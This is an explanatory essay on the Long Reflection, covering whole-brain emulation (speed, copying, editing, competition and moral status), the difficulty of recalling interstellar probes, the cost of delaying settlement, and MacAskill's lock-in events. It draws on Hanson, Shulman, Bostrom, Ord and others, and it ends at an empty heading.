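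They also distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match what a brain does, while an emulation must do so through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. The distinction matters for a Long Reflection, which would consist largely of questions the original person had never considered.

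Computers are closer to the scale that whole-brain emulation requires than brain data are. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on a Chinese supercomputer. The simulation produced resting activity, and its healthy version fired more steadily than its epileptic version. But its neurons were very simple, and the program drew their connections at random, using probabilities from MRI scans. The connections could not change with experience, so the model could not learn. The team saved computer memory by regenerating connections from a random seed whenever the program needed them. That would not work for an emulation, because its connections have to record what a particular person has learned.

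Other teams have simulated smaller brains in more detail. GeekWire (2025) reported on a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons that each had hundreds of interacting parts. The simulation also left out learning and the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust the activity of many neurons at once. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on both this simulation and the 2025 report, cautioned that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or wrong.

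Models of the fly brain have begun to reproduce behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues describe whole-brain models that correctly predicted which circuits control feeding and grooming. The company Eon Systems claims to have gone further by connecting a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body, which then showed several behaviours. The Decoder noted in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* that the company had not released the part that connects the brain to the body. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

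Stanford researchers plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported doubts about whether the twin would be useful or feasible. Such a model might help medicine and still be only a simulation.

Most forecasts put the first human emulation decades away. In 2014, Sandberg estimated a 50% chance of one by 2064. Costs have fallen quickly since then. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years and cost at least $7 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that new microscopy and AI tracing could do it in about five years for $100 million. Its author thought emulation was absurd in 2023, but now expects the first human emulation within a few decades. If most of these forecasts are right, AGI will probably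 arrive first.

### How AGI could speed up the work

AI has already replaced most of the manual work in mapping brains. Researchers traced the worm's roughly 300 neurons by hand with coloured markers, but the fly reconstruction relied almost entirely on AI, according to International Business Times (*Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*). *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) suggests that AGI could accelerate emulation much further by supplying skilled research labour. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. Even a few thousand AGI researchers would therefore transform the field.

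More researchers would not remove every delay, because someone would still have to build microscopes, scan brains and record from living animals. AGI might help most by working out which biological details an emulation can leave out, which no one knows yet. If AGI succeeded at this, emulation could follow within years, and society would have to deal with both at once.

AGI would weaken the commercial case for emulation, because cheaper AI systems might already do most jobs. People might still want to become emulations to avoid death, or to keep up with discussions among fast AI systems. Emulations would then have less effect on the economy, but society would still have to decide how emulations may copy themselves and vote.

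### Could software be a person?

In *Everything and More*, Eric Mandelbaum (2022) doubts that copying a connectome would copy a mind. The usual argument for emulation relies on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, regardless of what it is made of. This is plausible for beliefs. Perception causes beliefs, and people combine them with desires to decide what to do, so software with states that played this role could have beliefs. Mandelbaum finds the view much less convincing for experiences, such as seeing green. If experience depends on the chemistry of neurons, an emulation might need far more detail than a connectome provides, or might have no experiences.

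The philosopher David Chalmers argues instead that a silicon brain would have the same experiences as the original if it functioned in exactly the same way. He imagines surgeons replacing a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. If her experience of red turned into an experience of green along the way, she would never notice, because the chips would produce the same thoughts and words as before. Chalmers finds it implausible that she could fail to notice such a large change. His argument covers only perfect functional copies, so an emulation that left out something important could still lack experience or have a very different one.

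Emulations could take part in public life despite these doubts, because software that behaved like a person could work, argue and campaign whether or not it felt anything. But the doubts would make it harder to decide what society owed emulations.

### Speed

An emulation's subjective time is calendar time multiplied by its speed relative to a human. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would experience 100 years in 36.5 days.

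| Subjective years of reflection | Calendar time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 36.5 days |
| 500 | six months |
| 10,000 | ten years |
| 1 million | 1,000 years |

Emulations could therefore finish MacAskill's 10,000 years of debate in a decade, but hardware is still far too slow. They would have to run 1,000 times faster than a living brain, and the mouse cortex simulation ran 32 times slower than one, so it would need to be 32,000 times faster. Bradley and Saad mention a human-scale simulation of the cerebellum that ran 600 times slower than real time. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a system that has already run a much smaller model, of a small piece of cortex, 20 times faster than real time.

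A reflection at this speed would take little calendar time, but biological people could not follow it. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a biological colleague would wait 42 subjective days for that colleague to finish a one-hour speech and eleven months for them to get a night's sleep. Emulations would soon stop waiting, and biological people would learn the results after the debate had moved on.

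The emulations could pause to let biological people catch up. Suppose emulations running at 1,000 times human speed think for a subjective century, then stop for a calendar year while biological people study the arguments and vote on whether to continue. One hundred such rounds would contain 10,000 years of thought and take 110 calendar years, which is shorter than the reflection Ord describes. Biological people would keep a veto, but they would have only a year to judge a century of argument, so they would depend on summaries. Every fast emulation would also have to stop, since a group that secretly kept running would gain 1,000 subjective years on the rest during each pause.

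Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, so wealthy emulations could think for longer before each decision. Fast emulations would also struggle to converse over long distances. Light takes about 0.13 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth and back, which would feel like more than two minutes to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed. Emulations that wanted ordinary conversation would have to run close together in a few data centres, and whoever controlled those could interfere with the entire debate.

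### Copying

Copying would let one emulated person take over an election if every copy could vote. Suppose a country has 100 million biological voters, and one emulation copies itself once a day, as does every copy. After 27 days there would be about 134 million emulations, enough to outvote the biological population. At the 2022 hardware price of about $10 an hour per brain, running all of them for an hour would cost about $1.3 billion. If the price fell 100-fold, it would cost about $13 million, less than many political campaigns cost.

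Carl Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that many moral and political rules depend on facts about human beings that need not hold for digital minds. A society can let people have as many children as they like and give each child a vote at eighteen because human populations grow slowly. If people could create new adults in minutes by copying digital minds, society would have to restrict copying or change how it gives out votes.

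A limit on copying would protect equal voting, but someone would have to enforce it wherever there were enough computers to run an emulation, which could require intrusive surveillance. A voting age would be simpler, but lawmakers would have to choose between subjective and calendar years. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live eighteen subjective years in under a week and would experience eighteen calendar years as 18,000.

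Another option is to tie votes to the original person. All 134 million copies of an emulation would then share one vote, so nobody would gain power by copying themselves. This works well while the copies are still nearly identical. After decades apart, they might have different friends, projects and moral views. Each would then have a good claim to be a separate person, but would have almost no vote. Some might never have agreed to the copying. A fair rule might let the copies' voting power grow as their lives diverge, provided someone could measure the divergence without giving them an incentive to fake disagreement.

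Even without elections, copying could distort a consensus. As with majority votes among AI copies, agreement among a thousand copies of one philosopher would be closer to one opinion than to a thousand. But the philosopher could test her own reasoning by giving her copies the same arguments in different orders and checking whether their conclusions differed.

### Editing

People already change one another's values through education and advertising. Emulation would also let them undo a failed attempt and try again on the same person. An employer might make a thousand slightly altered copies of a worker, test them, keep the most obedient one, and erase the rest. The employer would not need to understand how the changes worked. Repeating this many times could produce a worker who sincerely agreed with everything the employer wanted.

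A Long Reflection is valuable only if people change their minds because of reasons. Editing emulated minds would make it possible to get agreement without giving reasons, and an observer could not tell from the votes alone whether people had been persuaded or edited. An emulation might protect itself by having an unaltered copy review each proposed change, though the copy could block improvements as well as abuses.

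Some edits to emulations might improve reflection by reducing fatigue, improving memory or increasing empathy. MacAskill thought people could pursue greater empathy throughout the Long Reflection. But people who disagree about ethics often disagree about which emotions help them see clearly, and someone who greatly increased empathy in most emulations could settle such a dispute by changing the people involved. Small, reversible edits that leave the original running would be safer, since both versions could then take part in the argument.

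### Lack of ageing

Emulations would have no bodies to wear out, so one person could follow a debate from beginning to end. In a Long Reflection among biological people, each generation would have to teach the next what it had learned, and the next would lose some of the understanding behind each conclusion. An emulation could also save copies of itself and later ask them whether its new views were reasonable.

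The disadvantage is that beliefs often change when a new generation replaces an old one. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in 2019 that, after eminent life scientists died, researchers from outside their circle published more in the dead scientists' fields and often produced highly cited work. If leading thinkers never died, newcomers might find it harder to challenge them. This would matter more in a reflection meant to correct moral errors, because the people who held the mistaken views would still be present and probably influential.

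Hanson expects emulated minds to become less flexible with experience, as human minds do, and eventually less useful than younger copies. No one knows whether a human mind could stay sane and open to argument for even 1,000 subjective years. A reflection that relied on emulations would need newcomers, and perhaps limits on how long anyone could hold an important position.

### Competition or unity

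In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes what a society of emulations might look like if emulation arrives before other forms of AGI and nobody strictly limits copying. If an emulated worker earns more than it costs to run them, someone can profit by making another copy. Copying would push wages down until they roughly covered the cost of hardware, energy and other necessities. Emulations would then work most of the time they were awake. Most would be copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people, perhaps fewer than a thousand.

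In Robin Hanson's scenario, a typical emulation runs about 1,000 times faster than a human, and the economy doubles roughly every month. The era might last only a year or two by the calendar, but it would feel like a millennium or more to the emulations. That would be long enough for Ord's centuries of reflection, but the emulations would spend the time working. Any that stopped to do philosophy would earn less and make fewer copies of themselves. After many rounds of copying, the population would consist mostly of emulations whose values suited the economy, even if no one had chosen those values.

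If each original person had one vote to share with all their copies, trillions of emulations would share fewer than a thousand votes, while billions of biological people kept one each. If every emulation had an equal vote, the copies of a few hundred people would have complete control.

Hanson thinks this world would contain a great deal of value, and he would prefer it to a reflection that never ended. He also expects biological people who own property to live comfortably from their investments. His view is reasonable if emulations' lives are mostly worth living, but competition would not ensure that. It would reward productivity, so happiness would survive only where it made workers more productive or where people could afford to protect it.

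Shulman reached a different conclusion in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He asked how copies would treat each other if emulation came first, without claiming that it would. An employer could train one emulation, save its state, and run a fresh copy for each task. Copies willing to be erased after their task would be cheaper, because nobody would have to support them afterwards, and they would also keep secrets better. Competition would therefore favour what Shulman called superorganisms, groups whose members cared more about the group than about their own survival.

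Shulman argues that a superorganism could act almost as one agent. Ordinary governments have to worry that soldiers will refuse orders or officials will steal, but a ruler who staffed an army with trusted copies of himself would have much less to fear. One group might therefore become strong enough to impose its values on everyone else, which would end a Long Reflection. The same loyalty could help protect a Long Reflection from catastrophe, since rival states might trust an agreement enforced by copies of inspectors they had both tested.

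Much of the disagreement depends on how long copies remain loyal to one another. Hanson also expects copies of the same person to cooperate closely, but he thinks large-scale coordination is hard and groups will continue to compete. Resetting workers to a saved state would keep their aims similar, which supports Shulman's view. But a worker who is constantly reset can't build up years of experience, so groups would still need some members who lived longer and whose aims might diverge. The most likely result may be strongly united groups that compete fiercely with one another, at least until one gets far ahead.

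To protect reflection under competition, people would need enforceable limits on copying and enough income to spend time on something other than work. If one group were dominant, people would need ways to divide its power, set up before the group became too strong to resist. A single authority that enforced the limits on copying could itself become the dominant group, especially if it used loyal copies to enforce them.

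### Moral status before mass production

People would need to decide how to treat emulations before making them in large numbers. Bradley and Saad illustrate why with Emma, a fictional emulation that a company builds from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she can barely think. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, her mental life resembles a dream or psychosis, and she becomes coherent only after about a million more. Her developers confine her, monitor her, and modify her goals to make her safe. If Emma is conscious, much of the harm happens before she can object.

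Bradley and Saad think developers should take such a system's interests seriously if there is a non-negligible chance that it has any. They argue for delaying such systems until people have resolved the ethical problems. Emulating one willing person would avoid some of Emma's suffering, but consent would still be difficult because a person can agree to a scan without knowing what later owners will do with it, and their decisions would affect every new copy.

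Mass production would also make it harder to decide correctly what status emulations should have. Companies that owned millions of emulations would lose money if society recognised the emulations' rights, much as slaveholders once did. If emulations already had votes, they might outnumber everyone else in a decision about their own status. A wrong decision could enslave billions of people or hand most of the future to software that experiences nothing.

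Shulman and Bostrom suggest that sharing resources might avoid some of the conflict. They imagine digital minds that could benefit far more from resources than humans do, and consider giving them 99.99% while humans keep 0.01%. The digital minds would get nearly all the benefit they could, and in a vastly larger economy humans could also be much richer than they are today. But this division makes sense only if the digital minds have interests, and it would not by itself settle who should control the future.

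People probably can't answer these questions by argument alone, because some of the evidence may come only from running emulations. A cautious society could start with a few volunteers, give them legal protection, and forbid anyone to copy or edit them without consent. Waiting would be bad for people who hoped that emulation would save them from death. If preservation kept enough detail, they could have their brains preserved and leave the decision to run an emulation until later. A preserved brain or a stored scan that nobody runs has no experiences, so society could protect their chance of being emulated without first creating millions of people whose rights it had not decided.

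## Why would settling other star systems be hard to undo, and what does waiting cost?

A self-replicating probe is an uncrewed craft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination. Once somebody has launched one towards another star, a society can't put off deciding what to do with it, as it could with a brain scan in storage. The probe may be travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, no message to stop it can travel faster than light, and it will start building when it arrives. Advocates of a Long Reflection therefore want to postpone such launches. The universe is so large that a long delay would put only a tiny share of it out of reach, although some people have good reasons to reject measuring the loss that way.

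### How few launches it takes

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know why no aliens have arrived here, and began by asking whether humans could reach other galaxies. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and to automate any task they can perform.

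Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that their replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself, would weigh 30 grams, including its AI and arms. They had in mind examples such as acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram and can grow into trees that make more acorns. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, taken from a detailed 1980 design that needed 500 years to reproduce.

The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a vast number of mirrors and solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines would take Mercury apart for material, powered at first by one square kilometre of solar panels. Each new collector would power more mining, so the work would speed up exponentially and finish in 31 years, with most of the planet dismantled in the last four. Fixed launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate objects with magnetic coils, would then fire the probes straight at their destinations, so the probes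 would need fuel only to slow down.

| Rocket used to slow down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These times assume that the swarm's entire output goes into the launches. With 500-tonne replicators, the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still short by astronomical standards. Each probe would build its own swarm on arrival and launch more probes at nearby stars, so two or three generations could reach nearly every star.

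The small number of generations makes lock-in more likely. Hanson pictured settlers advancing in short hops, with competition at each hop favouring those who cared most about expanding. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would go through far fewer rounds of such competition, so the aims of whoever launched first could spread across billions of galaxies almost unchanged.

Armstrong and Sandberg say their weakest assumptions concern rocket efficiency and dust. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade, so they allowed forty probes per galaxy. The number of probes needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as much dust, their formula gives about 700 trillion probes for each of the most distant galaxies. For slower probes, it gives at most about a thousand per galaxy. Settling the Milky Way would not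 require such speeds. They cite an older estimate that much slower ships could do it in 50 million to a billion years.

### Chasing a probe

Suppose a group launches a probe at half the speed of light, and ten years later a government on Earth sends another after it at 90% of the speed of light. Measured from Earth, the first probe has a lead of five light-years. The second gains 0.4 light-years every year, so it catches up after 12.5 years, at a distance of 11.25 light-years from Earth. In general, a pursuer at speed *u* needs *vT*/(*u* − *v*) years to catch a probe with speed *v* and a head start of *T* years.

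| Speed of the probe | Speed of the pursuer | Years to catch up after a ten-year head start | Distance from Earth in light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 12.5 | 11.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 80 | 72 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 1,100 | 1,099 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | never | none |

A probe already close to light speed is therefore practically impossible to catch. Even the slow probe in the first row could escape by stopping early. The nearest star to the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light-years away, so the probe would get there in 8.5 years, before its pursuer had left Earth. To arrive first, the pursuer would have to leave within 3.8 years of the original launch. If the probe travelled at 0.99 of light speed and the pursuer at 0.999, the government would have only two weeks to launch. It would also need to know where the probe was going, and fugitives could send probes in many directions at once.

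A radio message sent after a probe always overtakes it eventually. If the message left ten years after the launch, it would take another ten years to reach a probe travelling at half the speed of light, but 990 years to reach one at 0.99 of light speed. Even a message that takes that long is useful if the probe was designed to receive it. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, and a probe at 0.99 of light speed would take some 25,000 years longer than light to get there. Humanity could therefore launch the probe, reflect for 10,000 years, and still send its conclusions in time to reach the probe before it arrived.

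This plan would work only if the probe still obeyed orders after more than two million years and could recognise a forged message. It would not help against people who defied a launch ban, since they would have no reason to build a probe that accepted a recall.

### Keeping the law at a distance

Settlers at Proxima Centauri would wait about 8.5 years for a reply from Earth, so they would have to govern themselves from the start. A message and its reply would take roughly 200,000 years to travel between opposite ends of the Milky Way. By the time a ruling from a court on Earth reached a settlement across the galaxy, the people it judged would be long dead, unless they had stopped ageing, and their descendants might not recognise the court.

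In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) expected that competing groups in space would respond to attempts to restrain them by either fleeing at a large fraction of light speed or expanding as widely as possible and claiming resources. A dominant group might expand first to prevent anyone else from escaping. These conclusions assume that settlers can turn new resources into more factories and copy natural processes, including some mental ones. If they can, even a modest space-faring group could escape.

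In their 2013 paper, Armstrong and Sandberg imagined a dominant group placing "police probes" across most of the reachable universe. The probes could leave every galaxy untouched and act only when somebody arrived without permission. This would be an awkward way to protect a Long Reflection, because a government would have to launch first to stop others from launching, and then trust its probes for millions of years. It would also settle who controlled access to the galaxies, even though the question of what to do with them might stay open.

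Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes surveillance aboard each departing craft, so that rules can be enforced wherever settlers go. One reason is that punishment might come too late. Physicists can't yet rule out false vacuum decay, in which a bubble expanding at the speed of light would destroy every particle it reached. If a reckless settlement could trigger this, people elsewhere would get no warning. Forethought hopes that physics forbids it. If it does, the case for surveillance rests on more ordinary harms, such as settlers burning a star's resources to win a race to the next one.

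### Could later arrivals take a settled system?

Arriving first would matter less if a later fleet could easily defeat the settlers. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* argues that it could not, although its author warns that he is not a physicist. An important reason, given in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), is that invading ships can't count on equipment at the destination to slow them down. They must carry their own braking fuel, and the launcher must accelerate that fuel along with the ships.

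By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fission rocket that has to brake from half the speed of light needs a launch mass of about a million tonnes for every tonne it delivers, so an invader landing 500 tonnes would have to launch about 500 million. Defenders would not need to, and if they had arrived just thirty years earlier and built as fast as the Mercury plan allows, they might already control nearly all of a star's energy output. Their advantage would shrink if ships could brake with magnetic sails, which push against a galaxy's magnetic field instead of using fuel. An attacker could also send a 30-gram replicator to build weapons on site, but it would have to land undetected.

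An attacker who only wants to destroy a settlement has an easier task, because a weapon doesn't need to slow down. A laser beam gives no warning, since nothing can arrive ahead of it. But an attacker 100 light-years away sees the target as it was a century ago, and the beam takes another century to arrive, so the attacker must predict the target's movement over 200 years. A missile travelling at 0.99 of light speed could correct its course on the way, and light from its launch would reach the defenders only about a year before the missile, or sixteen days if it came from the nearest star.

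Small habitats might survive attacks by constantly changing course. Planets can't do that, and the largest energy collectors probably couldn't do it fast enough, so settlers might have to give up their most efficient equipment to stay safe. Sandberg thinks spreading out makes a civilisation hard to hit, whereas war in Earth orbit would be very dangerous because everything is close together. All these arguments assume that civilisations millions of years old would still fight with lasers, projectiles and ships. That assumption may prove as wrong as early expectations that aeroplanes would handle like boats.

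Settling other star systems would be hard to undo whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in a war between systems. If defenders usually win, whoever arrives first can keep the system, and the conclusions of a Long Reflection will matter there only if the residents choose to accept them. If attackers usually win, Earth could undo a mistaken settlement by destroying it, perhaps killing billions of inhabitants, but Earth would be vulnerable to the same weapons.

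### Galaxies that nobody can reach

Distance within the Milky Way only delays the correction of a mistake, but cosmic expansion can make correction permanently impossible between remote galaxies. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) explains that gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 neighbouring galaxies together as the Local Group, while the space between such groups is expanding at an accelerating rate. Light leaving Earth now will take longer to cover each further stretch of its journey, and it will never reach a galaxy that is currently more than 16.5 billion light-years away.

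Ord calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. It holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. Richard Gott and colleagues had found nearly the same boundary in *A Map of the Universe* (2005). Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that their fastest probes would reach fewer galaxies, partly because they counted only bright ones. They also assume that the probes coast, and so are gradually slowed by the expansion of the universe, whereas Ord assumes that travellers can stop and accelerate again.

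A traveller who wants to return, or even send back a report, can go only about 8.2 billion light-years, half the distance to the edge of the affectable universe. Seven-eighths of its volume lies farther away. Earth could send instructions to settlers there for a time, but it would never learn whether the settlers had followed them. After roughly 150 billion years, no signal will be able to leave the Local Group, and other groups of galaxies will be isolated in the same way.

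These limits depend on the standard cosmological model. Ord notes that measurements fit it well but do not exclude alternatives. If the acceleration of the universe's expansion faded enough, there would be no finite limit on the galaxies people could reach. If it grew stronger than the model predicts, expansion might eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a "Big Rip", leaving less time to use them. In either case, light speed would limit pursuit and messages to nearby stars just as it does now.

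### The cost of delay

The edge of the affectable universe moves inwards by about one light-year per year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. This agrees with Ord's rounded figure of one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year. In *The Precipice* (2020), he argued that the relative loss is what matters, though he acknowledged that losing galaxies might seem to call for haste. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has roughly estimated that delay loses society one-billionth of the total value per year, five times Ord's figure.

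| Length of the wait | Loss at Ord's rate | Loss at Christiano's rate | Chance of catastrophe if waiting adds a risk of one in a million per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 0.00001% | 0.00005% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 0.001% | 1% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.1% | 63% |

Waiting 10,000 years would mean losing about 30,000 galaxies. Even at Christiano's rate, the wait would be worthwhile if reflection improved what people did with the rest by more than one part in 100,000. Anyone who thinks moral inquiry makes any progress should find an improvement of that size easy to accept.

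As the last column shows, an extra annual risk of one in a million adds up to a loss of about 1% over 10,000 years, a thousand times the loss at Christiano's rate. The two losses are equal only when waiting adds a risk of about one in a billion per year, so the safety of the wait matters far more than the galaxies that move out of reach during it.

This calculation should include only the risk that waiting adds. One in a million per year is Ord's estimate of the natural risk to humanity, and settlements around other stars would protect against much of it. Deflecting asteroids or living elsewhere in the solar system could provide some of the same protection. The larger danger may be political. A world government that enforced the wait could become a tyranny, while an unregulated rush into space could start a war. Waiting might add a good deal of risk or reduce it, depending on which is more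 likely.

### Who would reject the sum

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) sets out what looks like the strongest case for hurrying, then argues against it. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy groups that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion biological people, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. With digital minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

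But galaxies last for billions of years, so a small change in the probability that settlement ever happens matters more than a large change in when it happens. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. At Christiano's rate, the same cut would justify a delay of ten million years, and at Ord's, about fifty million. According to the EA Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, writers now often use the phrase for the loss if expansion never happens. In the original sense, which was the loss from delay, a Long Reflection does cause astronomical waste, but only a tiny fraction of what could still be saved.

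Bostrom's conclusion holds for people who think value adds up across lives and counts equally whenever it occurs. He allowed that weaker versions of both conditions might be enough. But over thousands of years, even slight discounting changes the conclusion. At a constant discount of 0.1% a year, settlement that began 10,000 years from now would be worth less than a twenty-thousandth of settlement that began today.

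Speed also matters on a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway, but not the loss of people who might have been created. Bostrom argued that someone with this view has to balance the risk of extinction against the risk that people now alive will die before advanced technology can help them. A long halt to medical research would harm them greatly, but a halt to interstellar launches need not, especially if AGI arrives first and doctors learn to stop ageing. People could then live through the reflection and benefit from what followed, though those who wanted to leave a society that oppressed them would have to stay until the reflection ended.

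On other views, waiting does less harm than the table suggests. If a billion flourishing galaxies are hardly better than half a billion, losing a few thousand matters little, while extinction is still a disaster. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might welcome the delay, because careless settlement could spread suffering to places that now have none.

The sum also treats humanity as one agent, but competing groups would count the loss from waiting differently. In *Space races* (2018), Sandberg considered how fast a civilisation should expand when its competitor is part of the same civilisation. If two groups have equally fast probes and the same destinations, the one that launches a year later arrives second everywhere. Under a rule of first come, first served, it could lose everything they were competing for, even though humanity as a whole had lost only one part in five billion.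 Christiano thought that speed would matter at first mainly for claiming nearby stars under such a rule, and he expected people to replace the rule before settlement began. Unless they do, each group will have a strong reason to launch early, even if all would prefer to wait.

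## Is settlement beyond the solar system the main lock-in concern?

Settlement is the main lock-in concern only if the important choices are still open when the first probes leave. If somebody has already made those choices, settlement mostly spreads the result. If every group has a reason to launch early, settlement looks like the event most likely to cut a Long Reflection short. But launching probes on a large scale requires advanced AI, self-replicating factories, and a good deal of the Sun's energy, and anyone who has all of those may already be able to decide what happens to humanity.

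### Why settlement might matter most

The Sun is one of about 250 billion stars in the Milky Way, and people could in principle reach billions of other galaxies. MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures* that almost all the resources anyone will ever use therefore lie outside the solar system, and that how people divide them could shape the future for a very long time. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would end up with nearly everything. If governments auctioned star systems, the richest bidders would end up with nearly everything instead. Even a principled scheme would do lasting damage if the principle was mistaken.

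The owners could later trade star systems or give them away, but the result would still depend heavily on who started with what. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems are easier to defend than to conquer, though he isn't confident. Defenders could surround their star with dust, which would wreck anything that arrived at close to the speed of light. They could also threaten to destroy their own resources if invaded, so that an invader would gain nothing.

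Dispersal could also end any chance of a global agreement. While everyone lives in one solar system, messages take hours rather than centuries, and one set of rules can cover everybody. One forum writer on space governance argues that independent civilisations around many stars would make some disasters almost inevitable. If one settlement in a million would eventually do something terrible, such as create vast numbers of digital minds to torture them, then about 1,000 out of a billion settlements would do it. This estimate assumes that settlements choose independently, which they could avoid only by agreeing on common rules. Reaching that agreement would be much easier before anyone left the solar system.

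Interstellar settlement is also the standard example of an irreversible step. The Global Priorities Institute's *GPI research agenda version 2.1* keeps the example from the 2019 agenda, and *For A Deep Reflection* describes Ord's proposal as planning before humanity transforms the universe on a galactic scale. Critics of the proposal tend to use it too, warning that a world government able to prevent interstellar travel might freeze society. The example is popular because almost everyone can see that a departing probe is hard to recall. But settlement is not necessarily the most likely way to lose the future, and a less visible step could be just as permanent.

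### Events that could come earlier

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that events within the lifetimes of people alive today could affect the value of civilisation for as long as it lasts. He prefers "path-dependence" to "lock-in" because the future could keep changing. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligence, its government might later change completely, but which country had won could still make the future predictably better or worse.

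He names six events that could have such effects. Five of them could happen without anyone leaving the solar system.

| Event | How it could fix the future | Does it require interstellar settlement? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-enforced institutions | AI systems keep a constitution or treaty in force indefinitely | No |
| Global concentration of power | Rulers face no rivals and need not listen to critics | No |
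| The first immortal beings | The same people can hold power forever | No |
| Widespread design of new beings | Designers choose the values of the next generation | No |
| Strong self-modification | People make their own beliefs impossible to change | No |
| Widespread space settlement | The first owners of star systems can keep them | Yes |

The other five risks overlap, so their number does not show that settlement is a minor one. For example, a dictator who never aged could design loyal subjects and have AGI enforce the law, which would combine three of the risks in one catastrophe. The order in which the risks would arise matters more than their number. All five depend on AGI or on technologies that AGI would probably bring. Large-scale settlement would need much of the same technology and a huge supply of energy as well, so it would probably come later.

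Some of the five could happen without a dictator. Most new minds will probably be AI systems, and MacAskill expects people to be able to choose what those systems want. A well-meaning society might give all of them its present moral views, and so lose the new generations who might have noticed its errors. Strong self-modification could spread through social pressure. If a community expected its members to prove their loyalty by making some conviction unshakeable, no later argument could change it. A global dictator might still decide to reflect or give up power, but MacAskill thinks extensive reflection would become less likely because a dictator never has to justify their views to anyone. He also fears especially bad outcomes, since the people likely to seize such power are more prone to sadism and psychopathy than average.

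### Lock-in escape velocity

Finnveden and colleagues noted that rulers could secure their power in stages. MacAskill says that rulers who can keep doing this have reached "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, leaders of a world government who can very probably stay in power for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. The term comes from longevity research, where people could start to live indefinitely once medicine added more than a year of life expectancy each year, long before anyone had cured ageing.

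Whether the process leads to permanent rule depends on how fast the rulers' risk of losing power falls. Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years, 5% in the next twenty, 2.5% in the next forty, and so on. Their chance of never losing power is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which comes to about 81%. If the chance stayed at 10% in each period, they would eventually lose power, even though each period is twice as long as the last. In general, permanent rule is possible only if the risk per year falls faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is the time since they took over. But a 10% chance in each period would still give them a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or 10,230 years, which is longer than the 10,000 years MacAskill once suggested for the whole Long Reflection.

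The point of no return could therefore come before AGI exists. MacAskill thinks it might already be possible to reach lock-in escape velocity. The founders of the United States may have reached it, if their country wins the race to superintelligence and AGI then enforces institutions based on their liberal ideas. Nobody in 1787 could have known this, which shows how hard it would be to recognise the moment.

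MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at more than one in three. These are personal judgements, and he does not say how much of the fall in variance he attributes to settlement.

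A reader of that summary objected that several immortal rulers or AI-run institutions might have conflicting values and fight over them indefinitely. Natural selection would then keep changing which values survived, and the future would be no more settled than the course of evolution. This is a good objection to any argument that infers a fixed future from durable institutions alone. It fails if one group becomes too strong to have serious rivals, or if the rivals sign a treaty that their AI systems enforce.

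### Could one country outgrow the rest?

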